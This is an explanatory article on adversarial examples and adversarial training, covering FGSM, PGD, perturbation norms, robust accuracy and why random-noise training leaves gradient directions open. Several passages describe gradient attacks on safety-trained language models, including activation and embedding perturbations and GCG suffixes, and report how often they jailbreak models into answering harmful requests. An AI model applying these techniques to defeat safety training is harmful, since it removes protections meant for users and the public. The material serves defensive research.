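# Coverage of adversarial training against gradient-based attacks on neural networks

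## What are gradient-based attacks and adversarial training?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. For example, an altered photograph can look unchanged to a person while the model labels it an ostrich. Attackers who can look inside the model usually make such inputs with a gradient-based attack. They use calculus to find which small change to each pixel raises the model's error fastest, then make all those changes at once. In adversarial training, the standard defence, the developer runs the attack during training and teaches the model the right answers on the attacked inputs. Coverage is how far the resulting protection extends.

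Attacks on simple classifiers predate the deep-learning boom. Researchers were evading linear spam filters in 2004, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US standards agency NIST. The modern subject dates from 2013, when *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that barely visible changes make deep image classifiers fail, and coined the term "adversarial examples". Battista Biggio and colleagues independently found a similar attack that year. Szegedy and colleagues' method was slow because an optimiser had to search for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) replaced that search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which was fast enough to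 make training on adversarial examples practical. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) then wrote attack and defence as one optimisation problem and used a many-step attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), to solve the attacker's half. Papers from 2026 still use that formulation more or less unchanged.

### The loss and its gradient

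A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights and written θ. It takes an input x and returns a probability for each possible label. For CIFAR-10, a widely used benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, x is a list of 3,072 numbers, one for each of three colours at each of 32 by 32 pixels. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the network does on x when the correct label is y. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to y, so the loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1.

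A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each variable. In ordinary training, the variables are the network's weights. The developer computes how the loss changes with each weight and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL. For a CIFAR-10 image, this gradient has 3,072 entries, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as one colour value increases. The attacker computes it with backpropagation, the same algorithm used in training.

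The same calculation works for activations, the numbers that the network computes in its intermediate layers. If h stands for the activations of one layer, ∇ₕL gives the slopes with respect to them. This is useful for language models because text comes in discrete tokens (words or pieces of words). Nobody can add 0.01 to a word, but anyone with the model on their own machine can add 0.01 to an activation. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) attack safety-trained language models this way, one layer at a time, in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*.

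### Norms, budgets and threat models

A perturbation, written δ, is the change that the attacker adds. Its size has to be limited, since otherwise the attacker could replace the picture with another one. The L-infinity norm of δ is the size of the largest change to any single number. The L2 norm is the straight-line length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For δ = (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), the L-infinity norm is 0.1 and the L2 norm is about 0.173. The budget, ε, is the largest norm that the attacker may use.

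On CIFAR-10 the usual L-infinity budget is 8/255, which lets an attacker change each colour of each pixel by up to eight brightness levels out of 255. Changing all 3,072 values by that maximum produces a perturbation with an L2 length of about 1.74. This is far over the budget of 0.5 on the L2 track of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image models. But the L2 budget allows a single value to change by 0.5, about sixteen times the L-infinity limit. Because each budget allows perturbations that the other forbids, a robustness figure means very little without its norm.

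Budgets for activations are less settled. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* that neurons, unlike pixels, do not all share one scale. They tried a distance that corrects for this and found no clear difference in results. Gu and colleagues rescale each perturbation to match the mean and standard deviation of the activations it is added to, instead of setting the usual kind of ε. The perturbation therefore has exactly the same L2 norm as the activation vector, which is much larger than what "small" usually means in image attacks.

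The norm and the budget are part of a threat model, which specifies what an attacker may change, by how much, and with what knowledge. In their NIST report, Vassilev and colleagues call an attacker white-box if they know everything about the system, including its architecture, weights, and training data. A black-box attacker can do little more than send queries and read the answers, and gray-box attackers fall in between. Gradient-based attacks in their basic form need white-box access, but an attacker without it can still compute the gradient on a substitute model and try the resulting input on the real one, which often works. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that white-box assumptions are very strong, but defend them as a way to test a system against the worst case.

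### One step: FGSM

FGSM spends the whole L-infinity budget in one move:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, +1 or −1. Every number in the input therefore moves by exactly ε, up if that increases the loss and down otherwise.

A linear score shows why this step is the best choice. Suppose three inputs have weights (2, −1, 0.5), the loss rises with the score, and each input can change by at most ε = 0.1. The signs of the slopes are (+, −, +), so δ = (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), which raises the score by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.35. No other perturbation within this limit raises the score more, because each input already contributes as much as it can. Signs drawn at random would change the score by zero on average.

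The best direction depends on the norm. Under an L2 budget, the attacker should follow the gradient itself rather than its signs, which puts most of the change on the input with weight 2. A step of length 0.173 along the gradient moves the score by about 0.397, more than the 0.35 from the sign-based step of the same L2 length. But it changes the first input by 0.15, which exceeds the L-infinity limit of 0.1.

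For a linear model, FGSM finds the perturbation within the budget that increases the loss most. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of those perturbed by FGSM with ε = 0.25, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. A deep network is only approximately linear near any given input, so FGSM can miss the worst perturbation if the slopes change between the input and the edge of the budget.

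### Many steps: PGD

PGD makes the bet smaller by measuring the slopes again after each short move. With an L-infinity budget the loop runs as follows.

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original input.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every number by a small step α in the direction of its slope's sign.
4. Project: wherever a number now lies more than ε from its original value, set it back to the limit.
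5. Go back to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

In symbols, each round computes

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

where Π is the projection. For an L2 budget the projection shrinks an over-long perturbation back to length ε. (The loop climbs the loss; the "descent" in the name refers to descending its negative.) Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 model with seven steps of two brightness levels each and a budget of eight. Seven such steps could carry a pixel fourteen levels, so the projection has real work to do.

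PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. The loss of a deep network has many separate peaks within the perturbation budget, and PGD stops at whichever one it reaches. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the runs ended at different points with very similar losses. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based methods would not do much better. This inference is reasonable for the networks they tried, though they acknowledge that an isolated higher peak could exist.

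### Training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training chooses weights that make the worst allowed perturbation as harmless as possible:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of { max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) }

In practice, training alternates between the inner maximum, which is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum, which is the developer's. For each batch of training examples, the developer runs PGD against the current weights, then makes one ordinary weight update on the perturbed examples with their correct labels. With seven PGD steps, each batch takes eight gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training.

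The weight update treats the perturbation as fixed, although changing the weights would change which perturbation is worst. For smooth functions, Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut by showing that the gradient of the loss at the worst perturbation is also the gradient of the maximum loss. The theorem does not strictly apply here because common networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD only approximates the maximum. The practical justification is that the loss on attacked examples fell steadily when Mądry and colleagues trained this way. FGSM can replace PGD in the inner search and needs much less computation, but at larger perturbation budgets, models trained on it can still fail completely against PGD.

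Random-perturbation training has a similar formula with one change. It replaces the inner maximum with an average over perturbations from a fixed distribution, such as Gaussian noise:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of { average over random δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) }

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) compares the two objectives and traces the noisy version back to 1992. An average can never exceed a maximum, so low worst-case loss implies low average loss over the same set of perturbations, but the reverse does not follow. If one perturbation in ten thousand produces a loss of 10 and all the others produce none, the average is 0.001, and a developer watching the average would see no problem to fix.

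Latent adversarial training keeps the inner maximisation but perturbs the activations instead of the input. If f₁ is the part of the network before the chosen layer and f₂ the part after it, the attacker maximises the loss of f₂(f₁(x) + δ). *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) gives the practical reason to do this in language models: searching over discrete tokens takes a lot of compute, while PGD runs efficiently on continuous activations. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), the inner attack takes 16 PGD steps within an L2 budget of 6.0, at the embedding layer and three later layers. The attack lowers the probability of a harmless reply and raises that of a harmful one, and the weight updates do the reverse.

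### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack, so it depends on both the model and the attack. The 2017 CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. RobustBench's entry for the same paper is 44.04% under AutoAttack, a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks. An undefended model scores 94.78% on clean images and 0.00% under AutoAttack at the same budget.

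Those figures are now out of date. The ten leaderboard models that *Auto-ART* (2026) used as test cases range from 43.21% to 70.69% at the same L-infinity budget. Each of these numbers is an upper bound on the true figure, since a better attack could only lower it. Certified accuracy gives a lower bound. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines it as the share of inputs for which a verifier proves that no perturbation within the budget changes the answer.

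For language models, researchers more often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the unwanted behaviour. Replies have no single correct label, so they need a judge, and Gu and colleagues used another language model. They also count success in more than one way. The any-layer rate is the share of prompts on which the attack works at at least one layer of the network, and the worst-layer rate is the success rate at the single most vulnerable layer. If an attack succeeds on half the prompts at one layer and on the other half at a different layer, the any-layer rate is 100% and the worst-layer rate is 50%. The two rates are not comparable, because under the any-layer count the attacker gets 28 tries per prompt on a model with 28 layers.

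### What coverage refers to

The coverage of a trained defence is the set of perturbations and inputs on which the model still behaves correctly. A claim about coverage can be about directions within the perturbation budget, kinds of perturbation, or kinds of input. Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others.

The first kind of coverage is over the directions in which an image can be perturbed. For a given image, norm and budget, the allowed perturbations fill a region with thousands of dimensions. A model may classify almost all of that region correctly but fail in a small part of it. Random sampling would then suggest nearly full coverage, while PGD may well find the failures. Robey and colleagues make this distinction exact with a tolerance ρ. They count an input as lost only if more than a share ρ of its perturbations cause an error, while adversarial training counts it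 as lost if a single one does. The min-max objective aims at coverage in this stricter sense, because no allowed perturbation would fool the model if the worst-case loss were close to zero everywhere. The best model in the *Auto-ART* set still fails on about three images in ten.

The min-max objective in adversarial training constrains the network's behaviour only on the set of perturbations the developer specified. An attacker may go outside that set by switching from L-infinity to L2, exceeding the training budget, rotating the image, or changing activations instead of pixels. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) counted adversarial training among the few defences of that year that held up, but noted that training only on L-infinity examples gives limited robustness under other distance measures.

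A language model can fail on some kinds of input even when nothing is perturbed. It may refuse one phrasing of a request and comply with another, or carry a trojan, a hidden trigger that someone planted through the training data. Casper and colleagues train on perturbed activations, hoping to cover failures like these, and they state explicitly that they are not trying to defend against an attacker with access to the activations. A model trained by their method could therefore be vulnerable to a gradient-based attack on its activations and still meet all its developers' goals.

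## How much more damage does a gradient-directed perturbation do than a random one?

In a linear classifier, a gradient-directed perturbation moves the score about √d times as far as a random perturbation of the same L2 length, where d is the number of input dimensions. The ratio is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 388 for an ImageNet image with 150,528 dimensions. Ordinary deep image networks follow nearly the same rule over the range researchers have measured. The gap is much smaller when an attacker swaps whole words in a language model's input, where random changes already do a lot of harm.

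### The linear case

A linear classifier has score w·x + b, where w is the list of weights, and its label changes when the score crosses zero. The gradient of the score is w, so a perturbation of length ε along the gradient changes the score by ε‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the L2 length of w. A perturbation of length ε in a random direction u changes the score by ε(w·u), which depends only on the part of u that lies along w.

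That part is small. The squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1, and a random direction favours no coordinate over another, so each squared coordinate averages 1/d. Rotating the axes until w lies along the first one does not alter this. The part of u along w therefore has a typical size of 1/√d, and the two steps compare as follows:

gradient-directed: ε‖w‖

random: about ε‖w‖/√d, up or down with equal probability

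Nearly all of a random perturbation is parallel to the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes, so that part doesn't affect the score.

Suppose a CIFAR-10 image lies 0.5 from the decision boundary. A gradient-directed perturbation of length 0.5 reaches it. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each of the image's 3,072 numbers has a length of about 0.1 × √3072 ≈ 5.5, eleven times the distance to the boundary. But the noise's component towards the boundary is a single Gaussian number with a standard deviation of 0.1. The noisy image crosses only if that number exceeds 0.5, or five standard deviations, which happens about 3 times in 10 million. A tester who tried a million noisy copies of the image would probably see no error.

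Making random noise larger raises the error rate only slowly. The noise needs a length of about 12 to cause an error in 1% of draws, and about 28 (√d times the distance to the boundary) to cause an error in 16%. For comparison, an all-black and an all-white CIFAR-10 image are 55 apart if pixel values run from 0 to 1. If the boundary is flat, the error rate never exceeds 50%, however large the noise, because the noise is as likely to push the image away from the boundary as towards it.

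Under an L-infinity budget, the comparison depends on how the weights are distributed. The sign step of FGSM changes the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, while a step with random signs typically changes it by ε‖w‖. The ratio of these two changes is again √d if all the weights have the same size. If the weights follow a bell curve, it is about 0.8√d, or 44 for CIFAR-10. In a model that relies on a single input, the ratio falls to 1, because a random step changes that input by the same amount as FGSM and in the right direction half the time.

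In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard proved a version of the √d result for linear classifiers. They measured robustness to noise as the largest radius at which at most a chosen share of random perturbations change the label. With a 1% share and 3,072 dimensions, their bounds put that radius between 17 and 38 times the distance to the boundary, and the Gaussian calculation gives 24 times.

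The gap also appears in measurements on real images scaled to length 1. A linear classifier that separated handwritten 4s from 5s changed its answer after an adversarial perturbation of average length 0.08, but tolerated random noise of length 0.97. For aeroplanes and cars from CIFAR-10, the two figures were 0.04 and 0.94. The ratios are about 12 and 24, as the Gaussian calculation predicts for 784 and 3,072 dimensions. Classifiers with quadratic and cubic boundaries had ratios of roughly 10 to 24 on the same tasks. Their true ratios may be larger, because the search for the smallest adversarial perturbation could have missed a shorter one.

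### Between random and worst-case

An attacker may control only some of the input, or know the gradient only in part. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) studies a case between random and worst-case perturbations, called the semi-random regime. A subspace of m dimensions is chosen at random, and the attacker finds the smallest perturbation inside it that changes the label. With m = 1, the attacker can only move along one random line. When m equals the input dimension d, the attacker is unrestricted and the perturbation is the ordinary worst case.

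For a linear boundary, the attacker can use only the part of w that lies inside the subspace. Each squared coordinate of a random unit vector averages 1/d, so m of them add up to about m/d, and the usable part of w has length of about √(m/d)‖w‖. The perturbation must be longer to make up for this:

smallest perturbation in the subspace ≈ √(d/m) × smallest perturbation overall

If m is 1% of d, the factor is only 10. In the CIFAR-10 example, where the boundary is 0.5 away, a perturbation along one random line typically has to be about 28 long to reach it. If the attacker can optimise over ten random dimensions, the required length falls to 8.8. It falls to 5 with about thirty dimensions (1%) and to 1.6 with about three hundred (10%). Fawzi and colleagues conclude that a classifier that is highly vulnerable to adversarial perturbations is also vulnerable to noise that is mostly random and only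 mildly adversarial.

Their theorem for affine classifiers (linear ones with a constant term) bounds this factor above and below with a stated probability. The bounds are tight when m is large. For a two-class classifier of ImageNet photographs and m = 0.01d, the theorem guarantees a factor between 9.3 and 10.8 with a probability above 99%. At the size of a CIFAR-10 image, where 1% is only 31 dimensions, the guaranteed range is wider, from 6.4 to 20.5. For a single random line the bounds are very loose, from 0.3√d to 33√d at 70% probability, because some lines run almost parallel to the boundary and reach it only at a great distance.

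### When the boundary bends

Deep networks have curved decision boundaries, and curvature matters more for random perturbations than for gradient-directed ones because random ones travel further. Let r be the distance from the input to the boundary. A semi-random perturbation, restricted to a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space, travels about r√(d/m), nearly all of it parallel to the boundary. Over a parallel distance t, a boundary with radius of curvature R departs from a flat one by about t²/(2R), or r²(d/m)/(2R) for this perturbation. If that departure is comparable with r, the perturbation may reach the boundary sooner because it curves toward the perturbation, or miss it because it curves away.

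The condition in the 2016 theorem for nonlinear classifiers has this form. Fawzi and colleagues define curvature through the balls that fit against the boundary between two classes. At each boundary point they take the largest ball that touches it and stays on one side, and keep the smaller of the two sides' radii. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the smallest such radius anywhere on the boundary. A flat boundary has κ = 0, and a sphere of radius R has κ = 1/R. The √(d/m) law then holds, with somewhat wider limits, if

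κ · r ≤ (0.2/ζ) · (m/d)

where ζ is a constant slightly above 1 for large m. For m = 0.01d, the boundary has to bend with a radius of at least 500 times the distance to it. For a single random direction on CIFAR-10, the radius has to be more than 15,000 times that distance. The condition applies to each pair of classes separately, so the sharp corners where three classes meet do not violate it.

This condition is hard to check on a real network because κ depends on the single most curved point of a surface in thousands of dimensions. Fawzi and colleagues instead plotted two-dimensional slices through three networks, each containing the adversarial direction and a random one, and found the boundaries nearly flat away from the corners. But how curved the boundary looks depends on the slice. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a survey, shows slices near a single image where the boundary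 is strongly curved, others where it is flat, and one along two random directions where it is very far away. The worst-case condition may therefore fail for real networks even where the law holds. The law can still hold in such cases probably because a random subspace mostly misses the few directions in which the boundary bends.

### The law on trained networks

Fawzi and colleagues tested the √(d/m) law, where d is the number of input dimensions and m is the dimension of a random subspace, on four combinations of network and dataset. They used LeNet, a small early convolutional network, on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, and the larger VGG-F and VGG-19 on ImageNet. For each of 1,000 images, they drew a random subspace, searched for the smallest label-changing perturbation inside it, and divided its length by that of the smallest perturbation overall. They then divided the average of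 these ratios by √(d/m), so a perfect match would give 1.00. The results ran from 1.00 to 1.10 as m fell from a quarter of d to a hundredth. Individual images varied more, particularly on handwritten digits, where a hundredth of d is only about eight dimensions and the standard deviation reached 0.34.

This strongly supports the law in the range tested, but the range stops at m/d = 1/100. The experiment did not measure purely random directions, apart from an illustration on one photograph, so the full √d ratio for deep networks is an extrapolation, which on ImageNet goes from a factor of 10 to one of 388. Both lengths came from an approximate search, which can overestimate them. All four networks were undefended and dated from before 2017. Adversarial training changes the decision boundary, and the experiment did not test whether the ratio still holds afterwards.

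Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, extended the test to PGD, to a ResNet50 network on ImageNet, and to other norms. They fixed a budget and recorded how often the attack succeeded when it could change only m randomly chosen dimensions of the input's d. With an L2 budget, the success curves for different values of m coincided once they multiplied the budget by √(m/d), as the 2016 law predicts. With an L-infinity budget, the right multiplier was m/d. The linear case explains the difference, because under an L-infinity budget each dimension the attacker may change adds its own ε|wᵢ| to the score, so access to 1% of the dimensions gives about 1% of the total effect.

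Restricting the attacker to a few input values increases the budget needed much more under L-infinity than under L2. Under L-infinity, an attacker who needs a budget of 1/255 over the whole image needs about 100/255 to reach the same success rate on a random 1% of the values. Under L2, the budget increases tenfold. In both norms, Godfrey and colleagues found that success dropped markedly only when the attacker had fewer than about 10% of the dimensions.

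### Why the boundary is close in the first place

The √d ratio compares two distances but doesn't show how large either is. If the boundary were far from every image, even a gradient-directed perturbation would have to be large. Work on networks with random weights, where the mathematics is tractable, partly explains why the boundary is close. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proved that in a random convolutional network with two classes, one gradient step of length on the order of ‖x‖/√d changes the label with probability at least 95%.

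A simplified version of their proof, in which the attacker follows the gradient continuously, needs three facts that hold with high probability: the network's output is at most some constant a, the gradient at the input is at least C long, and the gradient changes by no more than C/3 within a distance of 2a/C of the input. The gradient therefore stays at least 2C/3 long within that distance, and following it that far changes the output by at least 4a/3. This is more than a, so the output's sign flips. The argument works because the network is almost linear over this short distance.

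Experiments on smaller random networks are consistent with this. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021), the inputs had length √d, but the gradient's length and the smallest successful step size both stayed about constant as d grew, so the perturbation shrank relative to the input. If the √d ratio also holds in such networks, a random perturbation would have to be about as long as the input to change the label, which is close to the 2015 measurements on linear classifiers.

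These theorems and experiments concern untrained networks, and Daniely and Mehalel also assume a fixed number of layers and smooth activation functions, which excludes the common ReLU. Training could in principle move the boundary away from the data, but ordinary training evidently does not move it far enough, since undefended image classifiers score zero under AutoAttack. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) plots class scores for trained networks. The scores barely moved along random directions, while the target class's score rose clearly along a direction that an attack had found.

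### How exact does the gradient have to be?

A direction can be far from the true gradient and still do much more damage than a random one. In a linear model, the fraction of the full effect that a perturbation keeps is the cosine of its angle to the gradient. A direction with a cosine of 0.4 does 40% of the damage, while a random direction in 3,072 dimensions has a typical cosine of 0.018. The effect of a sign-based step depends on the share of signs that are correct. If 60% are correct and the mistakes fall evenly on large and small slopes, the step keeps 20% of its effect (60% minus 40%).

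*Prior Convictions* (2018), a paper on attackers who must estimate gradients from queries, tested a perturbation that only partly follows the gradient. The perturbation matched the true gradient's sign on a random 20% of the coordinates and had random signs on the rest, so about 60% of all signs were correct. A single step in that direction still fooled an image classifier on more than 60% of images.

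Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, produced inexact gradients for language models in a more practical way. Computing a gradient normally takes a backward pass through the network, which is slow. They replaced it with a linear regression that predicts the gradient from the activations of an intermediate layer, after fitting the regression on examples where they had computed the real one. They then perturbed the embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each token at the model's input, and counted how often a model answered a harmful request that it normally refuses. On the requests in HarmBench, a safety benchmark, the attack success rates were:

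| Model | One step, exact gradient | One step, predicted | Ten steps, exact | Ten steps, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 6.8% | 35.6% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24.5% | 11.6% | 72.1% | 18.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 18.6% | 15.4% | 49.3% | 15.4% |

With one step, attacks using the predicted gradient succeeded about half to four fifths as often as those using the exact gradient. With ten steps, they succeeded far less often than those using the exact gradient, and on Qwen3-4B they did worse than with one step. Ciosek and colleagues suspect that the prediction errors compound from step to step. The one-step attack did much worse on a second benchmark, JailbreakBench. It succeeded on 4% of requests for Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 22% using the exact gradient, and on none for the other two models, compared with 6% for each. Each model was tested on only 50 requests, so 6% is three successes.

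In a separate one-step experiment on Qwen2.5-3B with an L2 budget, the predicted gradients had a cosine of 0.33 to 0.43 with the true gradient and matched 59% to 65% of its signs, about the same accuracy as in the 2018 image experiment. But greater accuracy did not guarantee more success. The exact gradient succeeded on 6.1% of HarmBench requests, compared with 12.6% for a predictor fitted on HarmBench and 20.7% for one fitted on JailbreakBench, although the JailbreakBench predictor had the lowest cosine. The exact gradient is the best direction only for changing the score of one target token with an infinitesimal step, so a finite step that has to change a whole reply can do better in another direction.

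The embedding experiments have no random control, so they compare rough gradients with exact ones but not with noise. The study does include a random baseline for attacks that add a suffix of real tokens to the request. The gradient-based version, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens, runs the model on a sample of them, and keeps the one with the best loss. On HarmBench it succeeded on 49.4% of requests for Qwen2.5-3B with exact gradients and 50.9% with predicted ones, while random suffixes succeeded on 5.9%. For Llama-2-7B the figures were 17.2%, 19.4% and 8.1%. A rough gradient is good enough for making the shortlist because the loss check removes bad suggestions. But the random suffixes had no loss check and only one attempt per request, so the difference reflects the search as well as the gradient.

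### Swapping words at the same positions

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, compared the two more closely, using 300 passages from Wikipedia articles. They chose 5% or 30% of the token positions at random. At each position, the gradient-guided attack, a version of HotFlip, used the gradient to shortlist the 50 tokens likely to raise the loss most, tried each of them, and kept the one that raised the loss most, if any did. For every swap the attack made, a control put a random token from the vocabulary in the same position, so the two versions of a passage differed only in their replacement tokens.

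The loss in the table is the negative log probability the model assigns to each token, averaged over tokens. Unaltered passages had a loss of 3.92 on the smallest GPT-2 model.

| Model | 5% of positions, gradient-guided | 5%, random | 30%, gradient-guided | 30%, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.38 | 4.81 | 11.03 | 8.52 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 5.07 | 4.54 | 9.87 | 8.41 |
| GPT-2 Large | 5.03 | 4.38 | 10.68 | 8.35 |
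| GPT-2 XL | 4.89 | 4.29 | 10.34 | 8.29 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.81 | 4.22 | 10.09 | 8.87 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.48 | 3.92 | 9.80 | 8.61 |

The gradient-guided swaps did more damage in every case, but by far less than a factor of √d. On the smallest GPT-2, they raised the loss about 1.6 times as much as random swaps at both rates. Chan and colleagues also let the models continue the text and measured how much the continuation changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. At 5% of positions, the change was 0.24 to 0.26 for gradient-guided swaps and 0.18 for random ones. At 30%, it was 0.61 to 0.64 for gradient-guided swaps and 0.57 or 0.58 for random ones. All six models are small and date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may not carry over to current models.

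The gap is likely so much smaller than for images for two reasons. First, a random token in the middle of a sentence is a large change that the model already handles badly, whereas the √d ratio describes small changes in a nearly linear region. Second, the attacker can choose only from the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Even if the loss were perfectly linear and the tokens' embeddings pointed in random directions, the best of these tokens would do only about four times as much damage as a typical one. An attacker free to move the embedding in any direction would do about 28 times as much, since GPT-2's embeddings have 768 dimensions.

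It is also unclear how much of the gap in this experiment comes from the gradient, because the attacker tries 50 candidates and keeps the most damaging one, while the control gets one random draw. When Chan and colleagues limited the attacker to the token that the gradient ranked highest, the loss on the smallest GPT-2 at 30% was 8.91, compared with 8.52 for random swaps. With 100 candidates it was 11.65, so most of the advantage appeared only when the attacker could test several candidates on the model. A control that tested 50 random tokens at each position and kept the most damaging one would separate the effect of the gradient from that of repeated trying, but Chan and colleagues did not run one.

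## Why does training on random perturbations leave the gradient direction open?

Random-perturbation training lowers a model's average loss over many directions. The gradient direction has almost no weight in that average, so a model can do very well on random noise even though a small step along the gradient still changes its prediction. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the same CIFAR-10 network once on random noise and once on PGD perturbations. Under PGD attack, the noise-trained version had 0.05% accuracy and the PGD-trained version had 49%. Much larger noise gives some protection along the gradient but ruins the images.

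### The loss to second order

For a small perturbation δ, the loss near an input x is approximately

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives, which describe how the slopes themselves change. The term g·δ grows in proportion to the size of δ and the last term grows with its square, so for small perturbations g·δ is much the larger of the two unless δ is nearly perpendicular to the gradient.

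Random noise is as likely to point down the slope as up it. If the noise on each input value has mean zero and variance η², independently of the others, g·δ averages to zero. The squared terms do not cancel, which leaves

average loss under noise ≈ L(x) + ½η² × (sum of the diagonal entries of H)

An attacker picks the δ that makes g·δ as large as possible, so the first-order term stays:

worst loss within the budget ≈ L(x) + ε‖g‖*

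Here ‖g‖* is the dual norm of the gradient g, the largest value of g·δ when δ has norm 1. Under an L-infinity budget, it is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components, and under an L2 budget, it is the gradient's Euclidean length.

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out the effect of the leftover term long before anyone had heard of adversarial examples. He showed that adding a little noise to the inputs leads to the same network as training on clean inputs with an extra penalty. For squared error the penalty is

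½η² × (sum of the squared slopes of the outputs with respect to the inputs)

Penalties of this kind, which keep a function smooth, are called Tikhonov regularisation. The full expansion also contains second derivatives of the network's outputs. Bishop showed that the terms containing them vanish at the best fit, because each is multiplied by the gap between the output and the average target, and a flexible enough network closes that gap. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the penalty has the same form except that each squared slope is divided by y(1 − y), where y is the predicted probability.

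Noise training therefore penalises steep slopes, but only weakly. Halving the size of the perturbations cuts the noise penalty to a quarter but the damage from a gradient step only to a half, so the penalty gets weaker relative to the damage as the perturbation budget shrinks.

### A worked example

For example, a linear classifier for CIFAR-10-sized images might have 3,072 weights, all equal to 0.01, and no constant term. Suppose its margin on one image is 0.9, so the score is 0.9 on the correct side of zero. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), is 0.34, and the model gives the correct label a probability of 71%. The perturbation budget is the usual 8/255, or about 0.031.

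Suppose first that every pixel value moves by 0.031 up or down at random. The effects on the margin mostly cancel, so it typically moves by 0.031 × 0.01 × √3072 ≈ 0.017 in either direction. The expected loss rises by about 0.00003, and Bishop's cross-entropy formula gives the same figure. The change in the margin would have to be 52 standard deviations from its mean to flip the label.

If every pixel value instead moves in the direction that lowers the margin, the changes add up to 0.031 × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96. The margin falls to −0.06, the label flips, and the loss rises by 0.38. That is about 12,000 times the increase from random signs, although both perturbations change every pixel value by the same amount.

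On clean images, increasing a weight lowers the loss at an average rate of about 0.0085 per unit, so training makes the weights larger. The noise penalty raises the loss at a rate of about 0.000002, which is more than 4,000 times smaller, so the weights still grow. With FGSM perturbations, training shrinks the weights, because a pixel contributes only 0.029 on average to the evidence for the correct label (0.9 / (3,072 × 0.01)) and an attacker can move the pixel by 0.031.

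### Counting directions and inputs

Another way to see the problem is to ask how often a random draw points anywhere near the gradient. The directions whose cosine with the gradient is at least t form a cap on the unit sphere. For t below about 0.7, the cone joining that cap to the centre fits inside a ball of radius √(1 − t²), so the cap's share of all directions is at most

(1 − t²)^(d/2) ≤ exp(−dt²/2)

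For d = 3,072 and t = 0.2, this is about 2 in 10²⁷. Training for 200 passes over the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images draws ten million perturbations. The best-aligned of them would typically have a cosine of about 0.09 with the gradient at its own image and do about 9% of the damage of a gradient step of the same length.

Even a cosine of 0.09 overstates how well the random draws cover the gradient direction, because the gradient differs from image to image and a draw that aligns well for one image is no use for the next. Each image gets only 200 draws, the best of which has a cosine of about 0.05. The gradient also changes as the weights change, so a draw that was well aligned early in training may be badly aligned by the end. PGD training avoids both problems by computing a fresh gradient for every image at every update.

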